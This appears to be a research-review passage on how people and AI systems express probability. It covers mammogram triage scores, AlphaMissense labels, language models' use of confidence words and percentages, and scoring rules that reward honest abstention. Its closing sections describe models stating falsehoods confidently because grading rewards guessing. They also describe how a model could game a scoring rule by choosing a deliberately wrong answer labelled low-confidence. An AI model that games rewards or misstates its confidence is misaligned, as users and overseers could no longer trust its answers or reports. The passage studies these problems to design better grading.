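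Current guidelines recommend printing the frequency next to the word, as in "very common, more than 1 in 10 people". In Wintle's experiment on intelligence terms, a range beside the word helped a great deal. But with medicines, people who see both the word and the number still overestimate the risk considerably. The everyday meaning of "common" may be too far from 1–10% for a number beside it to correct. If so, that is a reason to print only the number.

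### How many radiologists should read a mammogram?

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI system, Transpara, could identify which mammograms need both. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

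Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the first 40,000 or so women screened with AI:

| AI score | Vendor's label | Women | Cancers found | Share with cancer found | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low risk | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% | One |
| 8–9 | Intermediate risk | 6,351 | 30 | 0.47% | One |
| 10 | High risk | 2,875 | 208 | 7.2% | Two |

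The system also flagged the riskiest 490 of the high-risk examinations, and 136 of the women in this group had cancer. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39%, so they were clearly not just following the label.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and the AI group required 44.2% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

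Screening that finds more cancers could be finding harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out the 20% increase its designers had set as the limit. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, and two radiologists alone detected 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

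These results support the procedure as a whole, but they do not show that 10 was the best score at which to start using a second radiologist, because the trial tried no other cut point. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening, about 9% more than one reader finds alone. If that proportion held at every score, finding one extra cancer would take about 160 second readings at a score of 10, 2,200 at 8 or 9, and 54,000 at 7 or below.

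The cut point therefore puts second readers where they are most useful and avoids a huge number of nearly worthless second readings at low scores. Using only one reader for the middle group, scores of 8 and 9, is harder to justify. Ordinary double reading takes about 2,300 second readings to find an extra cancer, so a country that considers this worthwhile should want a second reader for these scores too. In the interim data, that would have increased the total number of readings by about 14% and found perhaps three more cancers. This estimate is rough, and the AI's marks may already help the first reader find many of the cancers that a second reader would catch.

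The labels would mislead anyone who read them as probabilities. About 7% of "high risk" examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, a likelihood classed as "low suspicion" in BI-RADS. Transpara's score is a rank, designed so that about a tenth of examinations fall into each level, so its meaning depends on which women are screened. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations scored 10. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms from the BreastScreen Australia program* reports 10.6% among women having their first screening. A rank is enough for allocating a fixed number of radiologists, but a woman who wants to know her risk needs a probability.

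Other screening programs use AI scores for different decisions and need different cut points. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one approach in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a high AI score sends the case to a joint review even if neither radiologist was concerned. For a program that let AI clear some mammograms alone, the boundary between 7 and 8 would matter most. In the interim data, clearing mammograms below that boundary would have saved about two thirds of the remaining readings but missed up to six of the 244 cancers found. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harms and benefits, and the label "low risk" is not enough to decide it.

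### AlphaMissense and the word "likely"

AlphaMissense, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicts whether changing one building block of a protein is harmful. It scores each such change, or variant, from 0 to 1. The guide *AlphaMissense Score* lists three categories: "likely benign" below 0.34, "ambiguous" from 0.34 to 0.564, and "likely pathogenic" above 0.564. The developers chose the cut points so that each of the outer labels would be right 90% of the time when checked against ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories have classified.

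AlphaMissense's standard is weaker than the laboratories' own standard for "likely pathogenic", though the two sound alike. One reason is that the laboratories require at least a 90% chance that each variant is harmful, while AlphaMissense's 90% is an average over the category. If four fifths of the variants in the category have a 97% chance of being harmful, the rest could have only a 62% chance and the average would still be 90%. Variants just above the cut point are the most likely to fall below 90%.

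The average also depends on the mix of variants. Suppose half the variants in the database are harmful and the label is right 90% of the time. Harmful variants are then nine times as likely as harmless ones to receive the label. For a new variant that starts at 10%, as in the points system, the label raises the probability only to 50%. This evidence is worth three points and leaves the variant in the middle of the uncertain tier.

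Later calibrations of the raw score were more favorable, but the two meanings of "likely pathogenic" still differed. In these calibrations, AlphaMissense can provide "strong" evidence of harm, worth four points, though sometimes for only a few variants. With no other evidence, four points raise the probability that a variant is harmful from 10% to 68%, which is still "uncertain". Evidence of harmlessness reached only the "moderate" level, worth minus two points. Because the starting probability is low, minus two points lower it to 2.5%, which makes the variant "likely benign" unless the laboratory requires a second kind of evidence.

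Another comparison covered 5,845 variants in 59 genes. Reviewers who applied the laboratories' guidelines classed 4,085 as uncertain, but AlphaMissense called only 403 of those "ambiguous" and gave the other 3,682 a firm label. Many of these labels may be correct. Even with a fair number of errors, they help researchers choose which variants to test first, because a wrong choice wastes only an experiment. But a surgeon who saw the same words in a patient's file could reasonably assume that the variant had met the laboratories' 90% standard.

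## Do language models use words and confidence levels consistently?

AlphaMissense converts its scores into labels at fixed cutoffs, so anyone can look up which scores count as "likely pathogenic". A chatbot has no such rule for when to write "likely". It learned the word from human writing, and later training may have changed how often it hedges, so researchers have to run an experiment to find out what its "likely" means.

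Researchers have run two kinds of tests. In one, they ask a model what probability "likely" means. In the other, they collect the answers that a model calls "likely" and count how many are right. A model that says "likely" means 70% could still use the word for answers that are right 95% of the time, or 40%. Under Directive 203's definition, 55% to 80% of the answers a model calls "likely" should be right. The best models now do well on the first kind of test, but even they do poorly on the second.

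### What do models take the words to mean?

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked what probability each one stands for. They asked each question ten times and compared the averages with a 1990 benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

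Between those fixed points, the models gave higher numbers than people. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were about 5 points higher on average, adding up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. The gap between models and people was 2.1 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that difference is weak, and it was no longer significant when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers.

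If models use words with these meanings, people will tend to underestimate the probabilities. For example, a patient might take "side effects are unlikely" to mean a 20% chance when the model used "unlikely" for 25%. That error is small compared with the disagreement among people, whose readings of "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points in Wintle's experiment.

The old benchmark may also exaggerate the shift. Wintle's readers took "likely" to mean 73% and "unlikely" to mean 29%, which add up to 102%, so the models may be closer to today's readers than to the benchmark. Those answers don't settle this, because many of the readers had access to the official ranges, which are symmetrical.

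The models' estimates for "possible" averaged about 51%, against 37% in the benchmark, and varied more from model to model than their estimates for any other word. Human estimates vary too. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people use or understand "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, and another collection of human ratings puts it at 46%. Sherman Kent chose not to assign odds to the word, which looks sensible for models too.

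Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also led some models to make mistakes. For example, the small model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the question's wording would occur in ordinary text.

These results are better than earlier ones. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English expressions but not others. The models diverged further from human estimates in Chinese contexts and when the prompt included gendered roles.

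In practice, a model may already treat the statement that "likely" is attached to as true or false, which neither test accounts for. Belem and co-authors (2024), whose work Petridis and colleagues summarize, found that models gave the same expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they already treated as true than when it was attached to one they did not. People do this too, but much less. A model summarizing an intelligence report could therefore make the analyst's "likely" stronger or weaker, depending on whether it already treated the analyst's claim as true.

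### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model agrees with itself. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that describes it. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked what number the phrase stands for. The average distance between the two numbers is the round-trip error:

| Model or method | Average error, in percentage points |
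|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |
| Directive 203's seven words, used perfectly | 4.6 |
| Answering 50 every time | 25 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited vocabulary. If a model's phrases stand for k evenly spaced numbers, each covers a range 100/k points wide, and a number in that range is on average a quarter of the width from the middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k points. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its average error could in theory have been as low as 1.7 points.

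By the same calculation, someone using the directive's scale who always chose the correct word and always read it back as the midpoint of its range would be off by 4.6 points. The best models, choosing their own phrases, are off by about the same amount.

The four weakest models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time, and Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Another small model, Gemma 4 8B, used about three different phrases when given the same number five times.

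However, a model could get a perfect score for self-consistency and still mislead readers, for example by translating 80% as "unlikely" and "unlikely" back as 80%. The test also doesn't involve the model's own uncertainty, because the researchers supply the number.

### Are "likely" answers likely to be right?

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer questions from seven datasets, on subjects including school mathematics, medicine and law, and express their confidence in words. For each phrase, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were right. They were testing whether a phrase such as "fairly certain" meant the same thing each time, even if people mean something different by it.

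Within one dataset, a confidence phrase's past accuracy roughly predicted its accuracy on new questions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. When the researchers applied one dataset's record to another, the error rose to 18 points. Asking the models for a numerical confidence gave an error of 17 points, but that comparison favors the phrases, because the researchers based the phrases' values on past accuracy and took the numbers at face value.

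Each phrase's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model used phrases consistently, it would say "fairly certain" less often on hard questions, and the phrase would be about as reliable there as on easy ones. The models seem to have kept favoring the same phrases as the questions got harder.

The directive's "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 80%. If a phrase's accuracy stayed within that range on all seven datasets, its standard deviation could not exceed about 13 points. The standard deviation was typically 23% of the phrase's average accuracy, or about 16 points for a phrase that averages 67.5%. GPT-4o's phrases varied less, by 16% of their average, or about 11 points for the same phrase, which could fit within the range.

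Chance explains part of this variation, because the researchers counted phrases that appeared as few as ten times. If answers with a given phrase are right 70% of the time, their accuracy will vary by about 14 points from one set of ten answers to the next. But the average variation was just as large among phrases that appeared at least 100 times, where chance would add less than 5 points.

### Fitting a value to each phrase

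If models use the words in their own way, a reader could learn what models mean by them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared this approach with reading the words as people do. They took human ratings of 115 expressions from earlier studies, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. They then prompted models to include such expressions in their answers and scored each answer by the average human rating of the expressions in it.

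AUROC measures how informative the scores were. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The human values did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, at 0.41, where wrong answers tended to use more confident wording than right ones.

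The researchers then used 300 questions from each dataset to fit a value for each expression to the model's record of right and wrong answers. They chose the values that gave the best logarithmic score, with a penalty for giving similarly worded phrases very different values. This raised GPT-4o's figure from 0.41 to about 0.6. In five of six comparisons, the fitted values also beat two methods that use the probabilities the model assigns to the text it writes. So the words carry information about correctness, but readers who rely on their everyday meanings miss some of it.

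For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the fitted values look very strange:

| Phrase | Human value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

GPT-4o probably wasn't wrong every time it called an answer "likely". The lowest fitted value is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers stretched the values to fill the scale, so the column is safer to read as a ranking than as success rates. Some phrases may also have appeared only a few times. Even if the column is only a ranking, a reader who assumed that "very likely" signals more confidence than "I think" would be badly wrong.

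Duan and colleagues describe one case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 expressed too little confidence and another in which it expressed too much. When asked how to bring on a sneeze, the model answered correctly but wrote that it was "not completely confident", though it gave the same answer in five other attempts. On a medical question, it was "fairly confident" about a wrong diagnosis, though its other attempts disagreed with one another. In both cases, repeating the question revealed more about the model's uncertainty than its wording did.

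Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on another's answers to the science questions, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72, so models seem to use confidence words in largely similar ways. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that values fitted to science questions would need checking before anyone used them for law.

### Mostly, the difference is between hedging and not hedging

A phrase expressing confidence could be a poor guide to correctness because the model's internal confidence is inaccurate or because its wording doesn't reflect that confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tried to isolate the second problem. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions repeatedly and used another model to check whether the new answers contradicted the original statements.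 If 2 of 10 new answers contradicted a statement, the model's internal confidence in it counted as 80%. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it.

The phrases did not differ much in confidence. The researchers measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence levels by their mean. The models scored from 0.08 to 0.29. For comparison, the top four words of Directive 203, taken at their midpoints, would score about 0.25. Several small models reached that level, but their phrases also changed meaning more from task to task. GPT-5 scored 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.08. If Gemini's phrases averaged 90% confidence, a typical phrase would be about 7 points from that average.

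Strong models may have less uncertainty to express because they give the same answer almost every time. Liu and Cohan reply that measured confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because the values could span the whole range even if nearly all of them were close to 1.

The order of the phrases looked more stable. In 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between the rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68. This seems to contradict Liu, Zong and colleagues, who found an average of only 0.21. Much of the difference probably arises because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When they removed it, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.88 to 0.27, though one small model's did not fall. Most models reliably distinguish between hedging and not hedging, but their choice between "probably"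 and "I think" adds little information.

Many chatbots rarely signal when they are unsure. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues also tested five commercial models, and found that hedges and emphatic phrases ranged from perfect indicators of correctness to misleading ones.

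When Liu and Cohan told each of four models that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty, the confidence phrases became even harder to tell apart in all four. Earlier work had found, though, that such a prompt brings a model's wording closer to what people would expect.

### How much of a 0–100 scale do models use?

Asking for a number might seem to avoid all this. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three favorites covered 78% to 92% of its answers:

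| Model | Favorite value | Share of answers with that value | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |

The last column shows that the questions were not easy enough to explain the high scores. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100, it was wrong about one time in five. Treating that "100" as 79% would improve the Brier score on those answers by 0.044, about 13 times the loss from rounding evenly spread beliefs to the directive's seven words.

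The reports each carried between 0.95 and 1.88 bits of information, as much as a scale of two to four categories used equally often. The directive's seven words can carry up to 2.8 bits, so a model that answers in percentages may be making fewer distinctions than an analyst who uses those words.

Language models tend to favor particular numbers even when the ends of the scale change. When Dai and Wang told models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, their confidence scores stayed near the top of the new range instead of spreading across it, and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the scores fell well outside the range. These models seem to treat "95" rather like a phrase, with a meaning learned from human text that a new definition only partly replaces.

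### Is a 0–20 scale better?

Dai and Wang then kept zero at the bottom and varied the top of the scale. The 0–20 scale gave the best results for all six models and for a seventh added for this comparison.

Their main measure starts by calling any confidence above a fixed cut "high". Let H be the share of right answers with high confidence and F the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The measure, called meta-d′, is

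z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A model with high confidence in 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones scores 1. If it had high confidence in only 16% of its wrong answers, it would score 2. Confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0. Unlike calibration, this measure does not penalize a model for being too confident across the board, as long as it is more confident when it is right.

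Dai and Wang also divide meta-d′ by a baseline, d′, to get an "efficiency", where 1 means no available information is lost. Psychologists use this ratio to separate how well people judge their own answers from how good they are at the task. But Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the same confidence reports, using a different cutoff, which makes the ratio harder to interpret.

The cut is a bigger problem. Dai and Wang rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1 and place the cut at 0.9 or 0.95. On short scales, only one or two values can exceed it:

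| Scale | Average efficiency | "High" with a cut at 0.9 | "High" with a cut at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

A model that answers 4 out of 5 when fairly sure and 2 out of 5 when doubtful gets no credit for the difference. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's most common answer, 95, counts as high confidence under one cutoff and low confidence under the other. Some of the differences between scales may therefore come from where the cutoff falls. A measure that covers all possible cutoffs would be fairer, but Dai and Wang leave that to future work.

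Other results do support the shorter scale. Calibration errors, which don't depend on this cut, were also lowest with 0–20 for all six main models. The advantage over 0–100 stayed the same when the researchers made the models' answers more random, and when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2. But the efficiency gains were modest. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and the largest increase was 0.08.

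This is probably because models make more use of a 0–20 scale. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's answers carried 1.48 bits with 0–100 and 2.85 bits with 0–20, equivalent to using about three categories equally versus seven. The 0–100 scale offered at least as many options, since the multiples of five alone give 21 values, but the models kept choosing the same few. They still favored round numbers with 0–20, but less strongly.

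This doesn't mean seven words would do worse than 21 numbers. The 0–5 scale spaces its values evenly, but most of the models' answers fall near the top of the range. The directive has a cut point at 95%, which might separate two of a model's most common answers. Nobody has tested the directive's words in the same experiment.

### How many thresholds can an operator set?

Companies often use confidence scores to decide which cases an AI system should handle alone and which should go to a person. They set a threshold and let the system handle every case that scores above it. A threshold can't separate cases with the same score, so the number of ways to divide the cases depends on how many different scores the model gives.

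In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted these levels for nine models on three sets of yes/no questions. They left out two combinations of model and question set in which the model's output was often unreadable. The other 25 had between 1 and 13 levels, with a median of 6. In a typical combination, 58% of cases shared the most common level. Suppose a model gives a score of 100 to 15% of cases and 95 to another 58%. An operator who wants to use a score cutoff to automate 50% of cases can automate 15% or 73%, but nothing in between.

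The confidence scores were often good at ranking, averaging 0.80 on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Part of this came from interpreting the scores correctly. A model that answers "no" with 95% confidence gives "yes" a 5% chance, and an evaluator who reads the 95% as the chance of "yes" will make the model look much worse than it is.

Sun and colleagues found a median of 6 levels, fewer than the 15 to 28 values Dai and Wang counted, but the two results are compatible. Sun and colleagues used test sets of about 300 cases, while Dai and Wang had at least 800 answers per dataset, which gives rare values more chances to appear. Sun and colleagues also counted a 10% chance of "yes" and a 90% chance as the same level, because both mean 90% confidence in the answer. In both studies, a few values account for most of the answers.

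To get more levels, Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about every case, such as whether a passage explicitly supports the answer. They then used cases with known answers to find the best weights for the replies. This raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 and the maximum to 282, nearly one for every case in the test set. The most common level covered only 3% of cases. GPT-5-nano still had a single level because its answers never varied.

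More levels did not usually improve the ranking. The combined score ranked cases better than the single number in only 4 of the 25 combinations, while asking the original question in ten different wordings did so in 9. For GPT-4.1 mini on medical questions, the narrower questions increased the number of levels from 6 to 105 but lowered the ranking measure from 0.95 to 0.67. Guessing would score about 0.62, so the many new thresholds this gave the operator hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

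Weaker models tended to do better with the extra questions, but strong ones often did worse. The method also takes ten times as many model calls, so an operator with a strong model should probably use it only when fine control over the threshold is worth these drawbacks.

Results were worse still when the researchers asked for confidence to three decimal places, which degraded the ranking in all six combinations they tried. The digits that rounding removes from human forecasts are often informative, but the extra digits here were noise, and asking for them also made the rest of the answer less useful.

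### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration replaces each reported confidence with a more accurate figure based on past results. It can correct Gemini 3.1 Pro's "100" to 79%, but every answer rated 100 then becomes 79%. If the model gave the same number to a simple sum and to a guess about an obscure law, recalibration cannot show which answer is more reliable. That information has to come from another source, such as more questions or the model's internal probabilities.

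Standard methods also keep the order of the scores, so they can't improve a ranking. Duan and colleagues improved one by fitting each phrase separately, which let "I think" move above "very likely". Their method still gives identical scores to answers with identical phrases.

Sun and colleagues report an apparent exception. In two models, they could read the internal probabilities of "yes" and "no", and recalibrating these usually increased the number of levels. For GPT-4o mini, the share of cases it could handle with at most 5% errors rose from 0–5% to 63–75%. But recalibration only made existing distinctions usable, by spreading out the original probabilities. Most of these were above 99%, so close together that rounding and a fixed list of thresholds had merged them. Recalibration would not have helped an operator who stored the exact probabilities and could set any threshold.

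A developer who sees percentages in a model's output should check how many different values occur, and how often, before deciding that words would be too coarse. If nearly all the percentages are 90, 95 or 100, replacing them with a few well-chosen words might lose little information, and switching from words to percentages might not add much either.

### Newer models and rounded forecasts

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced their newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o, which produced the strangest fitted values, is several generations old. The measurements can help researchers decide what to test in current models, but the exact figures will have changed.

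The studies show a mixed trend across model versions. In the round-trip test, size mattered more than version number. The full-size models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 had errors of 4.5 to 7.2 points, while the small GPT-5.4 nano was off by 27. In Liu and Cohan's study, Gemini 3 Flash's phrases kept their meaning across tasks better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but they differed less from one another (the measure of spread fell from 0.22 to 0.08). Newer models may understand the words very well and still use them to make few distinctions.

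Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 human forecasts to verbal categories, but nobody seems to have repeated this test with AI forecasts. It would be easy to run, because it needs only a record of a model's numerical forecasts and what happened. The result could depend heavily on how the test rounds the few numbers a model uses most. GPT-5.2 often answers 95%, which is exactly on the directive's boundary between "very likely" (midpoint 87.5%) and "almost certain" (midpoint 97.5%). On Dai and Wang's questions, where those answers were right 85% of the time, rounding them down to 87.5% would improve their average Brier score by about 0.009, and rounding them up to 97.5% would worsen it by about 0.006.

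## Can models be trained or graded so that honest categories pay?

Language models may use "likely" and "95%" so loosely partly because few tests or training rewards favor honest confidence. Developers can change both the tests and the rewards. The simplest scale has two categories, answering a question and saying "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the grader chooses t between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

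p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is above t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 points above 75%, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. Apart from a constant factor, this scoring rule is the same as the cut-point score for a scale with a single cut point at t.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or no answer. That sets t at zero, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently. Developers choose models and training methods by their test scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

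Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chats from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a lower mark than an answer with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column adds what each would score with a penalty of 1 point:

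| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three times as often. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

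### Which tests penalize errors?

Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. The JEE, an Indian engineering entrance exam, awards 3 marks for a right answer to a single-answer question and deducts 1 for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied similar "negative marking" to 31 language models, with the penalty set so that a blind guess scores zero on average.

Among tests designed for models, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic did the same with a "net score" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Each scheme implies a confidence level above which answering pays:

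| Test | Right | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| JEE, single-answer questions | 3 | −1 | 25% |
| Negative marking with four options | 1 | −1/3 | 25% |
| AA-Omniscience and Anthropic's net score | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Stricter versions from Kalai and colleagues | 1 | −3 or −9 | 75% or 90% |

The 25% penalties give a model no reason to abstain on a four-option question. The option it rates most likely always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so answering never loses points on average. *Check The Scoreboard* found that GPT-5 models rarely abstained under negative marking, while Command-R+, an older open model, often did. The GPT-5 models were following the better strategy, so their few abstentions are little evidence of whether they can tell when they don't know an answer.

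AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 specialist questions without multiple-choice options, is a harder test of that. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the best overall score because it declined more often when it didn't know the answer.

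AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only if they are confident and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that takes "confident" to mean at least 90% sure will lose points by declining questions on which it is 60% sure. Part of a low score may therefore come from misreading the instructions.

### Do models respond when they know the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. (Their preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty allows one model to be best under every rule. Otherwise, a cautious model can be best under one rule and a bold model under another, so a test that picks one rule will look arbitrary.

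In an early attempt, *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from the JEE, with and without the marking scheme. Including the scheme lowered GPT-4's net score from 308 to 198 marks out of 1,074, as it won fewer marks for right answers and lost more for wrong ones.

Newer models do better. Kalai and colleagues tested four on SimpleQA, and also tried a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question:

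| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated | Stated, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models the penalty raised the penalized scores of all four but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this remedy. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they weren't told the penalty, and would have done better by never answering.

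A model could fail in this way because its confidence is wrong or because it doesn't act on its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tries to separate these causes. It tells a model the penalty, asks for both a confidence level and a decision, and compares the resulting score with what the model would have earned by following its stated confidence. The two scores differed on two sets of very hard questions, and better calibration alone would not close that gap.

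Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties are limited because people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model that abstains correctly when given a 75% confidence threshold may still have no sensible default when a user asks about a medicine without giving one.

### Three levels of confidence

*Check The Scoreboard* also used a payment table with three categories, borrowed from a scheme for marking students. The models chose an answer and attached a low, medium or high level of confidence:

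| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Average score | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p | Below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 67–80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | Above 80% |

Moving from "low" to "medium" gains 1 point if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Moving from "medium" to "high" gains 1 and loses 4, so the chance must be above 80%. The table therefore rewards honest use of three categories with those cut points.

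The models reported high confidence on two easier sets of questions but not on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, so their confidence reflected difficulty to some extent. Their ranking under the three-level scheme was close to their ranking by accuracy. The ranking changed more when the models divided 100% among the options and received a Brier score. The three-level scheme may be too coarse to show much about calibration, because it treats 30% and 60% as the same and a model that always says "high" loses little on questions it nearly always gets right.

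This shows that graders can apply a scoring table for confidence categories to language models. Nobody seems to have trained a model on such a table, either for three levels or for the seven words of Directive 203.

### When the model also chooses the answer

A proper score may reward a model for choosing a bad answer, because a model reporting confidence in its own answer also chooses that answer, whereas an analyst forecasting an attack can't change whether it happens. Under the Brier score alone, a model that gives a surely wrong answer and states 0% confidence receives no penalty, while a model that honestly reports a 60% chance of being right averages a penalty of 0.24. If confidence were reported in words, the best strategy would be to give a deliberately wrong answer and label it "almost no chance".

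Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 point for a right answer. A model that states its true confidence then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then reporting its confidence honestly.

A smaller bonus would not be enough. With a bonus of half a point, the expected score is p² − p/2, which is negative for any p below 50%. A model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right would average −0.04, but could get 0 by being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so no bonus is large enough. With a 1-point bonus, a deliberate error scores better on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

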